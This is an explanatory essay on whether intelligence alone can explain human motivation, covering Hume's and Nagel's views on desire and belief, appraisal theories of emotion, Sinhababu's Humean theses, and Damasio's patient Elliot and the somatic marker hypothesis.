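# Can intelligence alone explain human motivation? Emotion, imagination and the making of goals

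## The question and its terms

Motivation is what starts, directs and sustains action. Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems, whatever the aim. The usual view is that people use their intelligence to get what they want, but this doesn't explain where their wants come from. In the eighteenth century, David Hume traced every aim to a passion, while Immanuel Kant thought that reason could set some aims on its own. Psychologists have studied this less than one might expect, because in most experiments on learning and decision-making the researcher gives participants a goal and ignores the goals they already had, as Molinaro and Collins observe in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (2023).

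### One decision, three jobs

Suppose a woman of fifty decides to learn the cello. She first has to think of playing it herself, perhaps at a concert or while wondering what to do with her evenings. She also has to care about the idea, since she could judge it perfectly feasible and remain indifferent. And she has to act on it, which means hiring an instrument, finding a teacher and practising on days when she would rather not. Plenty of people who care about learning an instrument never book a lesson. Asking whether intelligence can supply motivation therefore means asking separately about having the idea, caring about it and acting on it, and the answers may differ.

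In this report, a goal is a represented future outcome that someone is committed to bringing about or avoiding. Molinaro and Collins define it in nearly the same way, as "a representation of a future state an agent is motivated to realize". Both definitions include motivation, so the woman's idea is only a possible goal when it first occurs to her. Some psychologists use the Rubicon model to describe the change from a possible goal to a goal. Before committing, people weigh costs and benefits fairly conservatively. Once they have committed, they focus on carrying out the goal and become more optimistic about succeeding.

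People pursue a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Hiring the cello is an instrumental goal. Nobody in this debate denies that intelligence can produce instrumental goals, since reasoning can work out that one needs a teacher. The dispute is over final goals, which can be hard to identify. *A Niggle at Nagel*, by the philosopher Charles Pigden, describes someone who wants a good time tonight and so wants to go to the movies. The good time consists in seeing the film, so the film isn't exactly a means to it. The good time may itself serve a further end, such as getting out of a low mood. Similarly, the woman with the cello may not know whether she wants to play for the sake of playing or to fill a house that has gone quiet.

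"Desire" has a wider sense in philosophy than in conversation. It covers any state that disposes a person to bring something about, whether or not the person feels it. A woman who practises her scales every morning and feels nothing in particular about it still has a desire in this sense. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume described "calm desires" that people know more by their effects than by any sensation, such as the love of life and kindness to children. He thought that people regularly mistake them for reason, because reason is calm too. The Humean theory of motivation, named after him, is the view that every action needs a desire and that beliefs alone never motivate.

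### What "emotion" covers

An emotion is a response, such as fear or joy, that combines appraisal, bodily change, feeling and a tendency to act. This definition includes all four because theorists agree fairly well on the typical ingredients but disagree on which is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker takes the bear to be dangerous, the heart speeds up, the experience is unpleasant, the face changes, attention narrows and the legs are ready to run. Some theorists identify the fear with the feeling, others with the evaluation of the bear as dangerous, and others with the readiness to act. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the nature of emotion remains highly controversial.

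Whether motivation needs emotion depends partly on what an emotion is. If an emotion is a conscious feeling, then people seem to act without one all day long, and the woman at her scales is a counterexample to the claim that motivation needs emotion. William James's theory, the best known of this type, identifies fear with the awareness of one's own trembling and racing heart. John Dewey and other critics asked how emotions could matter as much as they seem to if they follow the bodily reaction and don't influence what people do.

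Suppose instead that emotion depends mainly on appraisal, the process by which a person registers what a situation means for them. Appraisal theory, which the psychologist Magda Arnold launched in 1960, takes this view. It explains why people can respond to the same event with different emotions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*, one person responds to losing a job with anger and another with joy because they evaluate the loss differently. Arnold proposed that people appraise events by whether they are good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. People feel fear, for example, when they appraise something as bad, not yet present and hard to avoid. Later theorists proposed more dimensions than Arnold's three. Richard Lazarus had six, including whether the event bears on the person's goals, whether it helps or hinders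 those goals, who deserves blame or credit, and how well the person can cope. Klaus Scherer and colleagues had sixteen, in four groups.

An emotion that involves all this already includes much of what we would otherwise attribute to intelligence, such as estimating chances and assigning causes. But Lazarus's list also shows a limit of appraisal, since a person can appraise an event as helping or hindering a goal only if they have one. Rainer Reisenzein's belief-desire theory, a relative of appraisal theory, makes this dependence explicit. In his example, a voter wants her favourite candidate to win but believes the candidate will lose. News of a victory surprises her because it contradicts the belief, and pleases her because it fulfils the desire. Without the desire, she would be surprised but not pleased. Appraisal therefore helps explain how an old concern attaches itself to a new object,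 as when a lifelong love of music makes a cello in a shop window look like an opportunity. It explains less well where the earliest concerns came from. Molinaro and Collins find a similar circularity in their own account, in which goals determine what counts as a reward and rewards in turn raise the value of goals. They are inclined to accept this circularity and suggest that it may help explain habits and addiction.

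Whether an appraisal motivates anyone is a separate question. Some philosophers have identified emotions with judgments, so that anger at a colleague is the judgment that the colleague has behaved unjustly. The standard objection is that a person can make that judgment without being motivated to do anything about it. Robert Solomon answered that the relevant judgments contain a desire, as fear contains the desire to flee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that if such answers broaden "judgment" to fit every counterexample, the theory becomes trivially true. A Humean can make the same move by declaring that any belief that motivates someone must have contained a desire.

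In the widest sense, emotion is the same as valuation, the process, felt or not, by which a brain gives options more or less weight in choice. Motivation obviously needs emotion in this sense, since a chooser who gave every option the same weight would have no ground for picking one. The claim that motivation needs emotion leaves much to investigate only in an intermediate sense, where emotion means the appraisal of how things bear on one's concerns, because the claim seems false of conscious feelings and nearly empty of valuation. It seems better to use "valuation" for the wide sense and keep "emotion" for the composite response.

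### The argument that intelligence widens what people can want

Imagination means representing what is not present to the senses, including what has never happened. Creativity means producing ideas that are new and valuable, at least to the person who has them. In *Explaining Imagination*, Peter Langland-Hassan (2020) reports a general consensus on these two conditions. Like the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, he counts an idea as new if the person has not had it before, even if others have.

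With these in hand one can state an argument that gives intelligence a real part in motivation:

1. Nobody can pursue a goal they have not thought of.
2. Thinking of new goals takes imagination.
3. Imagining new possibilities is an exercise of intelligence.

Conclusion: intelligence widens the range of goals that people can want.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because a goal is defined here as a represented outcome. A newborn's hunger drives behaviour without any identifiable represented outcome, so the newborn has a need but not a goal in this sense.

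Premise 2 has good support. Langland-Hassan asks how people could think of unobvious possibilities except by thinking, in a rich and elaborated way, about the merely possible. He finds no close link between this ability and vivid mental pictures, which unimaginative people also have. The obvious objection is that people copy many of their goals, but copying reduces the imagination a new goal takes, probably by a lot, without eliminating it. Psychologists use the term goal contagion for picking up a goal by watching another person pursue it. A child who decides to become a doctor because a parent is one still has to represent a future self as a doctor, which takes a modest kind of imagination.

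Premise 3 is the most open to attack. Langland-Hassan grants that creativity often draws on general reasoning and problem-solving, but argues that the most valuable creative work also relies on associative trains of thought that are not inferences. If he is right, someone who equates intelligence with reasoning should reject the premise as it stands. Much of it still holds under the wider definition used here, which includes learning and problem-solving. It would be safer to say that intelligence and imagination together widen the range.

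Even if we accept the conclusion, it covers only the first of the three jobs. A clever and well-read person can think of forty instruments to learn and not want to learn any of them. Here, saying that someone *can* want a thing means only that the thing is available to be wanted, and it doesn't follow from the premises that they will want it.

A school contest described by Langland-Hassan illustrates the gap. His son's science teacher gave each group of pupils six sheets of notebook paper, ten inches of tape and five paper clips, and asked them to build the tallest free-standing structure they could. The winners taped sheets into cylinders and stacked them three floors high. This was creative by the usual standard, since the pupils had never built such a thing and it worked. But the teacher had set the goal, so the pupils only had to invent a way to reach it. Their ingenuity is not evidence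 that they would have thought of building paper towers on their own, much less that they would have wanted to.

Caring about an activity may also affect how people think. *Creativity and Imagination*, a summary of research at the University of Pennsylvania, cites past findings that people who do creative work for its own sake tend to be more creative. This is a correlation as reported, but if caring about an activity does lead people to have more ideas, a theory in which thinking always comes before caring is too simple.

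### Three positions

On the Humean view, desire or need supplies all final goals. Reason, for Hume, only directs an impulse that comes from elsewhere. It can show the woman that lessons lead to playing, but this won't move her if she doesn't care about playing. PSI theory, developed by Dietrich Dörner and C. Dominik Güss, is a related view in modern psychology. *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving* (Güss, Burger and Dörner, 2017) lists the theory's five basic needs: existential needs such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, sexuality, affiliation with a group, certainty, and competence. The need for certainty, for example, becomes active when things deviate from a set point, which differs from person to person. Which need prevails at a given moment depends on its strength and on the estimated likelihood of success. According to *PSI* (Dörner and Güss, 2013), people use perception,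 memory and planning to satisfy these needs. On this account, the cello would presumably serve competence, or affiliation if she hopes to join an orchestra. Intelligence still influences which need prevails, because it produces the estimate of success.

Güss and colleagues' 2017 paper offers little evidence for this purpose. They infer the needs from a transcript of one person thinking aloud while playing a computer game about fighting forest fires. When the player complains that he can't work the water supply and it's making him mad, they take this as a sign of a frustrated need for competence. That may well be right, but the experimenters had given him the goal of putting out the fires.

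Rationalists hold that reason can supply some final goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant held that people can act from the thought of duty even against their inclinations, and that reason is much more than a slave to the passions. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that a belief about one's own future welfare can produce a desire with no earlier desire behind it. Neither philosopher has to claim that people act without desires. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) explores a position that Nagel described but did not adopt, on which all motivation involves desire but desires are themselves open to rational assessment. Someone who holds this position can still reject Hume's account of where desires come from. The disagreement with Hume is therefore about whether reasoning can produce a desire that no earlier desire explains.

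A third group doubts that one can separate the two sides cleanly enough to ask which supplies the goals. Appraisal theory lends some support to this doubt. Scherer defines an emotion as a set of synchronised changes in most of a person's subsystems, including appraisal and action tendency, and in later work with Agnes Moors he suggested that each appraisal serves to determine what the person is ready to do. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa similarly claims that complex behaviour depends on brain networks whose parts do not divide into cognitive and emotional ones. Güss and Dörner (2017), in *The importance of motivation and emotion for explaining human cognition*, come close to this view when they call the interaction of motivation, emotion and cognition the real strength of human intelligence. One can believe, as they do, both that needs are the source of goals and that the systems are thoroughly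 entangled when they operate.

### What each position predicts

These positions should have different implications for a person who keeps their intelligence but loses emotion or drive. Neurologists have described patients who come close to each kind of loss, including some with severe apathy. In medicine, apathy means a marked loss of self-started, goal-directed behaviour.

A Humean should expect little change in a person who loses only their feelings, because calm desires can continue without them. If the person loses their desires too, they should still be able to describe possible goals and work out how to reach them, but they should not start on any. If such a patient gets up when a doctor asks, the Humean has to identify some desire that survived, perhaps a wish to oblige.

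A rationalist should expect a patient who has lost desire to still act in some cases, such as seeing a dentist because they believe a tooth will hurt next month, or keeping a promise because it was a promise. If the patient does neither, the rationalist can reply that practical reason has failed too, and that intelligence tests don't measure it. Pigden objects to a similar move in Philippa Foot's ethics, where anyone unmoved by the right considerations is not fully rational; he thinks it wins the argument by definition. To avoid this objection, the rationalist would need a test of practical reason other than whether the patient acts. Kant's position is harder to interpret, because he held that the moral law produces a feeling akin to pain when it checks a person's inclinations. A patient who could feel nothing would lack a feeling that Kant expected in anyone moved by duty.

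People who think intelligence and emotion are inseparable should expect that no patient loses emotion and keeps intelligence fully intact. On their view, the loss also damages thinking, for instance the ability to judge which facts matter or when to stop deliberating, and if the patient scores normally on an intelligence test, the test has missed the damage. Their prediction could be proved wrong only if they name in advance the tasks on which the patient will do badly.

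## Whether a belief about future pain can move someone by itself

Ruth has no toothache, but her dentist showed her an X-ray of a decayed molar and told her it would start to hurt within a month. She believed him and booked a filling the next morning. Her brother Martin has a tooth in the same state and believes the same thing. He hates pain while he is in it, but he is indifferent to the thought of pain next month, and he doesn't book a filling.

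Both have thought of having the tooth filled, but they differ in whether they care and act. Ruth's intelligence gave her the belief about her tooth. Philosophers disagree about whether that belief could have made her care by itself or only together with a desire she already had.

### Hume's arguments

Hume tried to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and that it can never oppose a passion. He divided reasoning into two kinds, one that works out relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, and one that learns from experience what causes what. He thought hardly anyone would claim that arithmetic moves people. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts, and without a purpose like that he would have no use for the total.

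Ruth's belief about her tooth concerns causes. In Hume's account of such beliefs, the prospect of pain makes a person averse to it, and the aversion then spreads to whatever reasoning shows to be a cause or effect of the pain. Ruth therefore comes to dislike the decay and favour the filling. If she had been indifferent to both the decay and the pain, she would not have cared that one causes the other. Hume concluded that the impulse comes from the aversion and that reason only directs it. Martin fits this account well, since he knows the same connections but has no aversion for reason to direct.

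A prospect of pain, however, is something a person believes in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume thought that ideas of pleasure or pain produce motivating passions only when the person believes that the pleasure or pain exists or will exist. So Hume accepted that a belief about future pain can cause a new aversion, and in this passage he mentions no earlier desire to avoid pain. He denied only that the aversion comes from reasoning, by which he meant the discovery of connections. Someone could accept the whole passage and still hold that Ruth's belief was enough to create her desire, given human nature. Many later Humeans would add that she already had a standing aversion to pain.

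Suppose that Ruth also dreads the drill and goes anyway. Hume argued that her reason can't literally have overcome her fear, because only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back. If reason could produce such an impulse, it could also have moved her when she had no fear to overcome, and Hume had already concluded that reason can't move anyone by itself. He inferred that another passion must have overcome the fear. This argument gives no new reason to a reader who rejected his earlier conclusion, because it uses that conclusion as a premise.

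Hume's remaining argument is that passions, unlike beliefs, represent nothing. Ruth's belief represents her tooth as decayed, and it is true or false depending on the tooth. But when Hume is angry, he thought, his anger doesn't refer to some other object any more than his being "more than five foot high" does. For Hume, a thing contradicts reason when it is a copy that disagrees with its original, so a passion can't contradict reason because it isn't a copy of anything. He allowed that a passion can rest on a false judgment, but held that the mistake is then in the judgment. If the X-ray turns out to belong to another patient, Ruth will stop wanting the filling, just as a person stops longing for a fruit on learning that it tastes bad.

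Martin is therefore not being unreasonable. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". If Martin knows that a week of toothache is much worse than an hour in the dentist's chair and doesn't care, he has made no error that better reasoning could correct.

The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept as it stands. Ruth's aversion is to toothache, not spiders, and it is hard to describe the difference without saying what the aversion is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hume, interpreters disagree about how to read the argument and whether it is sound. A Humean can fall back on the weaker claim that desires are about things but don't assert anything. Ruth's wish that her tooth won't hurt is not a prediction that it won't, so no fact about the tooth could make the wish false.

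### Desires that nobody feels

Hume would say that Ruth went to the dentist because of a calm passion, a kind of desire that people mistake for reason. Besides instincts, he counted among the calm passions a "general appetite to good, and aversion to evil", by which he meant wanting good things and disliking bad ones simply as such. This describes Ruth well, since she has no particular feelings about next month but has a settled dislike of bad things happening to her.

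A calm passion can be a strong one. Hume thought that strength of mind is the calm passions prevailing over violent ones such as rage or terror, though nobody manages this every time. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, describes a powerful desire with almost no feeling attached. If someone offered Sinhababu's family $100 for him to jump out of a fourth-storey window, he would refuse without seriously considering it, so he would never picture the fall or feel terror. His desire to stay alive would still determine his choice. If a billionaire offered $100 million to Doctors Without Borders on the same terms, Sinhababu would have to think about it, and as he imagined hitting the ground, the same desire would become violent.

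Ruth's calm on the telephone is therefore no evidence for or against Hume. Anyone can say afterwards that a calm passion moved her, but a belief that moved her by itself would have felt much the same. Humeans need an independent reason to think she had the desire.

### Direction of fit

The best-known modern reason comes from Michael Smith. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls him the most prominent contemporary defender of the Humean view, which Law describes as fairly standard in the philosophy of mind. Smith's argument uses the idea that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit: beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires aim to make the world fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* explains the contrast by how each state responds to contrary facts. If a second X-ray shows a healthy tooth, Ruth should give up her belief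 that it will hurt. But if she learns that the tooth is about to hurt, that gives her no reason to give up her desire to avoid pain, so she has the tooth treated.

In outline, the argument of Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, runs as follows:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. A state that the world is supposed to fit is a desire.

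Conclusion: anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

Ruth's goal is a month without toothache. She believes that the toothache is coming, so her belief cannot be that goal. Martin has the belief without the goal, which on this account fully explains why he stays at home.

The philosopher Philip Pettit replied in the same journal the same year. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), he praised Smith for clarifying the debate but thought Smith had missed the central issue and had not settled it in the Humeans' favour. One weakness is that Premise 3 counts any state with the right direction of fit as a desire, whatever produced it. The argument can show that Ruth has a desire when she picks up the telephone, but her belief could have produced that desire a minute earlier.

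Smith's later work helps with a different problem, which is that people rarely mention their desires when they explain their actions. If someone asks Ruth why she booked, she will talk about the tooth. Russ Shafer-Landau has used similar observations against Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that a person who resists a temptation will say he believed resisting was right and won't report a desire. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still holds that an intrinsic desire and a belief about means together explain each action, but he places both in the background. In the foreground, the person attends to a fact, such as the state of the tooth, which moves her only because of the desire and belief behind it. If so, we should expect Ruth not to mention her desire even if it played the largest part in moving her.

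Shafer-Landau also describes a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, finds the work doesn't interest her and discovers that she loves carpentry. He thinks she enrolled because of a false belief about her own desires. A Humean can answer that she wanted the pay or wanted to please her parents. The story doesn't rule out either explanation, and neither do most everyday examples in this literature, including Ruth's.

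Unlike Hume, Smith thinks reason can sometimes criticise Martin. He holds that a person's feelings and dispositions to act should cohere, so someone who is pleased to imagine an outcome for its own sake should also be disposed to bring it about when they see how. By the same standard, Martin is incoherent if he winces at the thought of next month's toothache and does nothing about it, but not if he feels nothing at the thought. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to go further by asking which desires all people would share once their beliefs and desires were beyond rational criticism. He now thinks the approach he took there does not work.

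### Nagel's motivated desires

Seventeen years before Smith's article, Thomas Nagel explained in *The Possibility of Altruism* why the presence of a desire does little to settle whether a belief can motivate by itself. He distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, from motivated desires, which people arrive at by deliberating. Ruth's desire for a filling is motivated, since people don't want fillings the way they want food. A Humean will say that her desire must depend on an unmotivated one, perhaps an aversion to pain. Nagel thought that recognizing a reason is sometimes enough, without an unmotivated desire.

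According to Nagel's argument, if Ruth booked the filling because she believed it would prevent a toothache, it follows that she wanted to prevent a toothache, because that is part of what it means to act for such a reason. Nagel inferred that mentioning the desire does not yet identify anything that helped to cause the booking. In the passage that Pigden quotes, he calls the desire "only a logically necessary condition" of her belief's having moved her. Pigden calls such a desire a conceptual shadow.

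Nagel's argument has been widely influential. Philippa Foot applied it to a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. She thought "want" in such a case indicates "a motivational direction and nothing more". John McDowell used the argument to claim that a person's view of the facts can motivate by itself. Jonathan Dancy extended it to every desire, including those Nagel had accepted as real causes.

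Pigden thinks the argument at most defeats a bad argument for Hume, which infers from "she did it to avoid pain" that a desire caused her to do it. It can't show that no such desire caused her action. If a spark ignited the gas, it follows that there was a spark, but the spark was still a cause. Whether Ruth's desire resembles the spark depends on whether ordinary talk of wanting is about causes, and Pigden believes it is. The argument therefore leaves open whether Ruth's belief created her aversion to next month's pain or only activated it.

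Nagel bases his own argument on how people think of themselves over time. Ruth believes that she will be the same person next month and that next month is as real as today. If she will have a reason to want the pain gone when it arrives, she has a reason to prevent it now. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, notes that the desires in Hume's account can vary between people and within one person over time, whereas Nagel bases rational action on impersonal, timeless reasons.

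On this view, Martin has failed to take in that the person with the toothache will be him. That would be convincing if he talked about his future self as a stranger, but he may fully understand it. He may have told his employer that he expects to miss a few days of work, and bought painkillers for a friend to use next month while refusing to buy any for himself. A follower of Nagel can still call him irrational. Even if that is correct, a claim about how Martin ought to respond to his belief doesn't explain what made Ruth respond to hers. She may meet Nagel's standard because, like most people, she is averse to being in pain later.

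### Beliefs that are also desires

Nagel conceded that a desire accompanies every intentional action. Some of Hume's other opponents think that certain beliefs move people directly. Smith (1989) attributes to McDowell and Mark Platts the view that cognitive states alone may constitute a person's motivating reasons. One version proposes a single mental state, nicknamed a "besire", that is both a belief and a desire. Ruth's conviction that she ought to prevent the toothache would then itself move her to go to the telephone.

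According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Little argues that one state can have both directions of fit without contradiction, because each direction applies to a different proposition. Ruth's state fits the world with respect to "this toothache ought to be prevented" and is directed at changing the world with respect to "this toothache is prevented".

People may not have such states. If a conviction and the motivation to act on it are one state, nobody can have the first without the second, but Martin seems to. He agrees that he ought to get the tooth treated and feels no inclination to go. Shafer-Landau considers a similar objection about people who believe they have a duty to give to famine relief but feel no inclination to give. He replies that some competing motive is stronger, or that their other beliefs differ. A competing motive would not explain Martin's case,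 because he has nothing better to do that afternoon. A difference in belief might explain it, but only if we had evidence of that difference besides his failure to go. Some philosophers of virtue accept that an isolated belief may fail to move people, and say that a belief is sure to do so only when it is part of a fuller understanding of how to live. If they are right, Ruth needed that understanding as well as a belief about her tooth.

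Michael Huemer argues that beliefs can motivate in *Moral Motivation*, an essay based on a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism*. He divides motives into appetites, emotions, prudence and impartial reasons. He thinks "desire" in ordinary English covers only appetites and emotions. Stretching the word to cover all four makes it trivially true that every intentional action comes from a desire. Ruth acts from prudence, so she acts without a desire in the ordinary sense.

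Huemer also argues that Hume's theory seems right because people test it on descriptive beliefs, such as the belief that the airport train is leaving shortly. This belief favours boarding the train only if one wants to get to the airport. But the belief that it would be *good* to go to the airport already singles out a goal.

But by Huemer's own distinction, Ruth's belief about future pain can't move her by itself. "My tooth will hurt next month" describes an event, just as the belief about the train does. She also needs to believe that the pain would be bad for her, which is easy to overlook because almost everyone believes it. Even then, a person can single out a goal without caring about it. Martin may sincerely agree that toothache is bad for him and remain unmoved. Huemer claims only that such judgments change what people do "at least sometimes", so he needs to explain why they don't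 always do so. A Humean can already explain this by saying that the person's desires differ from one occasion to another.

Huemer has a stronger objection to moderate Humeans, who want to call Martin irrational without appealing to objective value. They might say that rational people give weight to the desires they will have later, and that a student who parties the night before a test is irrational because she ignores how unhappy she will be with the result. But Odysseus knows he will desperately want to sail towards the Sirens, and he is rational to have his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't. Huemer explains the difference by saying that passing the test is objectively good and sailing to one's death is objectively bad. If he is right, Martin is making a mistake because he disregards something bad, not because he will later want the pain to stop. But this argument is about what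 justifies an action, which Huemer himself distinguishes from what causes one. Hume could therefore be right about what caused Ruth to go even if Huemer is right about what would justify Martin in going.

### Sinhababu's two theses

Sinhababu states the Humean theory more precisely than most of its defenders. His version has two parts:

- **The Desire-Belief Theory of Action:** desire is necessary for action, and action requires no mental states other than a desire and a means-end belief.
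- **"Desire Out? Desire In!":** reasoning can change a desire as its conclusion only if its premises include a desire.

Sinhababu says that Nagel and McDowell accept the theory of action but reject the thesis about reasoning. T. M. Scanlon rejects both. Smith's *The Moral Problem* contains nothing like the thesis about reasoning. Without this thesis, Sinhababu thinks, reason could produce new desires with no help from old ones, which would make it the master of the passions. He applies both theses only to human beings and allows that other possible creatures might work differently.

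The theses apply easily to Ruth. She is averse to pain, including later pain, and believes that a filling will prevent some. She reasons from that desire and that belief to wanting the filling. Her reasoning depends on her aversion covering later pain. Martin is averse to pain only while he has it, so that desire gives him nothing to reason from when his tooth doesn't hurt.

Critics suspect Humeans of winning by calling every motive a desire, so Sinhababu describes what desires do besides motivate. They direct people's attention towards things they associate with what they want. They cause pleasure when the desired outcome becomes more likely or is vividly imagined, and displeasure when it becomes less likely. Vivid images also strengthen desires. Sinhababu distinguishes positive desires, which bring delight at success and disappointment at failure, from aversions, which bring anxiety at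 the prospect of something and relief at escaping it. Ruth's desire is an aversion. We would expect the X-ray to worry her and an early appointment to relieve her, but not thrill her. Sinhababu can therefore explain why she truthfully says she has no desire to go to the dentist, since "desire" in everyday speech often means only the positive kind.

His account also covers the case where Ruth keeps meaning to call but doesn't. She can picture the needle and the drill in detail, but thinks of next month's ache only abstractly. Sinhababu thinks that in weakness of will, the vivid image strengthens one desire enough to control behaviour, while the calmer desire still directs attention and so controls the person's judgment about what to do. He takes the point about images from Hume, who used an example from ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the other Greeks' ships, but the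 assembly was told only that it was advantageous and unjust, and voted it down. Hume suspected that a vivid description of naval supremacy might have changed the vote.

Stephen Darwall offers the most direct challenge to the thesis about reasoning. His character Roberta, who has grown up in comfort, sees a film at university about textile workers with lung disease and low wages. Shocked and dismayed, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall holds that her awareness of the suffering moved her and that she needed no earlier desire to relieve it. Sinhababu takes her shock and dismay as evidence that she already wanted people not to suffer, because people feel this way on learning that the world is further from what they want than they had thought. Darwall objects that someone with such a desire would have given suffering more thought before the film.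 Sinhababu replies that he strongly desires that his mother not come to harm, yet most days he doesn't think about it.

He then imagines a man named Pinkerton who watches the same film, pictures the workers' lives just as vividly and decides to help the company break the union. Pinkerton is somewhat sadistic and dislikes working-class people. What he learned from the film moved him in the opposite direction because he began with different desires. Martin and Ruth are a less extreme example of the same kind of difference.

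Darwall's side can answer that Roberta's belief that the workers were being wronged produced both her dismay and her decision. Sinhababu responds by appealing to simplicity. Everyone accepts that desires move people who are hungry or thirsty, and everyone needs aversion to explain why a person surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves away. If desire and aversion also explain the cases of Roberta and Ruth, we don't need to add a process in which a belief creates a desire without help from an existing desire.

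This is only a modest reason to prefer the Humean theory, because a simpler theory can be wrong. For example, the body cools itself both by sweating and by widening its blood vessels, so a theory that included only one of these would be simpler but incorrect. Sinhababu's evidence is also weakest for beliefs about future pain. Roberta's dismay is a visible sign that she already had a desire, but Ruth may book her filling without feeling anything that would indicate one.

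### Observations that could bear on the dispute

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it remains unclear whether this dispute is about the concepts of belief and desire or about how minds work. Little thinks the dispute depends on larger theories of agency and responsibility. Parts of it do seem open to evidence. Nagel and Sinhababu disagree about what was in Ruth's mind before she saw the X-ray. Detecting a desire in her as she dials would not help, since both expect to find one there.

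If Sinhababu is right, the woman was already averse to future pain, so an earlier all-clear should have relieved her and a vivid description of an abscess should have made her uneasy. A desire can lie dormant for years, so a psychologist testing for the aversion would have to provoke it rather than ask whether she had been thinking about her teeth. Sinhababu would find it hard to explain people who showed no sign of the aversion in such a test but still began to protect themselves once they learned a fact about their own future.

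People like Martin would be informative too, if we could test their beliefs separately from their actions, for example by seeing whether he would bet on the toothache or advise Ruth to book. If he does both and remains indifferent, his belief is not enough to move him, and it is hard to maintain that such a belief is always also a desire. Studies of moral judgement and choice after brain injury come close to this test. But one Martin would not show that Ruth's belief needed help from a desire. Something in Martin might block a belief that is enough by itself to move Ruth, just as damp can stop a match from lighting when striking it would otherwise be enough.

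Experiments in which people imagine their futures could test whether vividness strengthens motivation, as Hume thought. They would be less useful for finding out where the motivation comes from, because a vivid image might strengthen an old desire or, as Bernard Williams's work on imagination suggests, help form a new one.

Part of the disagreement may remain. Almost everyone is disposed to become averse to a pain on learning that it is coming, and this disposition may or may not itself be a desire. We can use Sinhababu's list of what desires do to decide. If the disposition also directs attention and produces worry and relief before the person expects any particular pain, it is a desire, and Ruth reasoned from it. If it only turns a belief about coming pain into a new aversion, calling it a desire adds nothing to what Hume said about the prospect of pain, which Nagel could also accept.

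## Patients who reason well and decide badly

Martin is fictional, but neurologists have met people a little like him. The best known is a patient whom Antonio Damasio called Elliot in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. Elliot had been a good husband and father with a responsible job in business until he developed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed it along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. He recovered physically and still did very well on intelligence tests, but he could no longer run his own life.

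Nine years before the book, Paul Eslinger and Damasio published a case report on a patient they called EVR. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible, at home and at work, until he had an operation for a brain tumour at 35. The operation left him with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, treat Elliot and EVR as the same man, and the two accounts are similar enough that there is little reason to doubt it.

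### What Elliot could and couldn't do

EVR's measured intelligence was superior, so when he failed to meet his responsibilities, people thought he was malingering. His working memory, attention, estimation and flexibility of thought were all normal or better. Yet Elliot needed prompting to get up and go to work. At work, he might stop in the middle of sorting documents and spend the afternoon considering whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. EVR could take hours to choose a restaurant. He would compare menus and seating plans, drive round to see how busy each place was, and still not decide. He made larger decisions quickly by comparison, and much worse. He went bankrupt after going into business with an unsuitable partner, and two marriages ended in divorce.

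Damasio talked with Elliot for many hours and saw no sadness or frustration about any of this. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects that once stirred him strongly no longer did. One man's report of his own feelings is weak evidence, but Dunn and colleagues note that later tests on patients with similar damage found altered bodily responses and reports of feeling to emotional but not neutral material.

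In a study published in 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether the injury had erased EVR's knowledge of how people behave. They gave him stories about social problems. In one, someone has broken a spouse's flowerpot, and he had to think of ways to keep the spouse from getting angry. In another, a bank teller hands over too much money, and he had to say how the story might continue, so that they could see whether he thought of consequences unprompted. In other tests, he had to find means to a social goal, predict what would happen next in a cartoon, and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better. Damasio reports that after listing many workable options, EVR said he still wouldn't know what to do.

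Elliot could think of possible goals, the first of the three jobs, as well as anyone, and he could foresee where each option would lead. But the tests only required him to say what a person might do, not to choose an option and live with the result. The tests therefore don't show whether he failed to care about the outcomes he described, or cared about them but couldn't use that concern to choose.

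### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation was that Elliot's loss of feeling had caused his bad decisions. He called it the somatic marker hypothesis, from the Greek word for body. Suppose a healthy man considers going into business with an acquaintance who has a bad reputation. On Damasio's account, roughly the following happens:

1. The man has had dealings with unreliable people before. They ended badly, and his body reacted with a tight stomach or a racing heart.
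2. His brain learned to connect that kind of situation with that bodily state. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the crucial area for linking the two.
3. When he now imagines the partnership, his brain brings back part of the old state. It can do this by actually changing the body, which Damasio calls the body loop, or by simulating the change within the brain, which he calls the "as-if" loop.
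4. The revived state marks the option as bad. The man may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may influence him without his noticing.
5. He drops the option early and saves careful reasoning for the few that remain.

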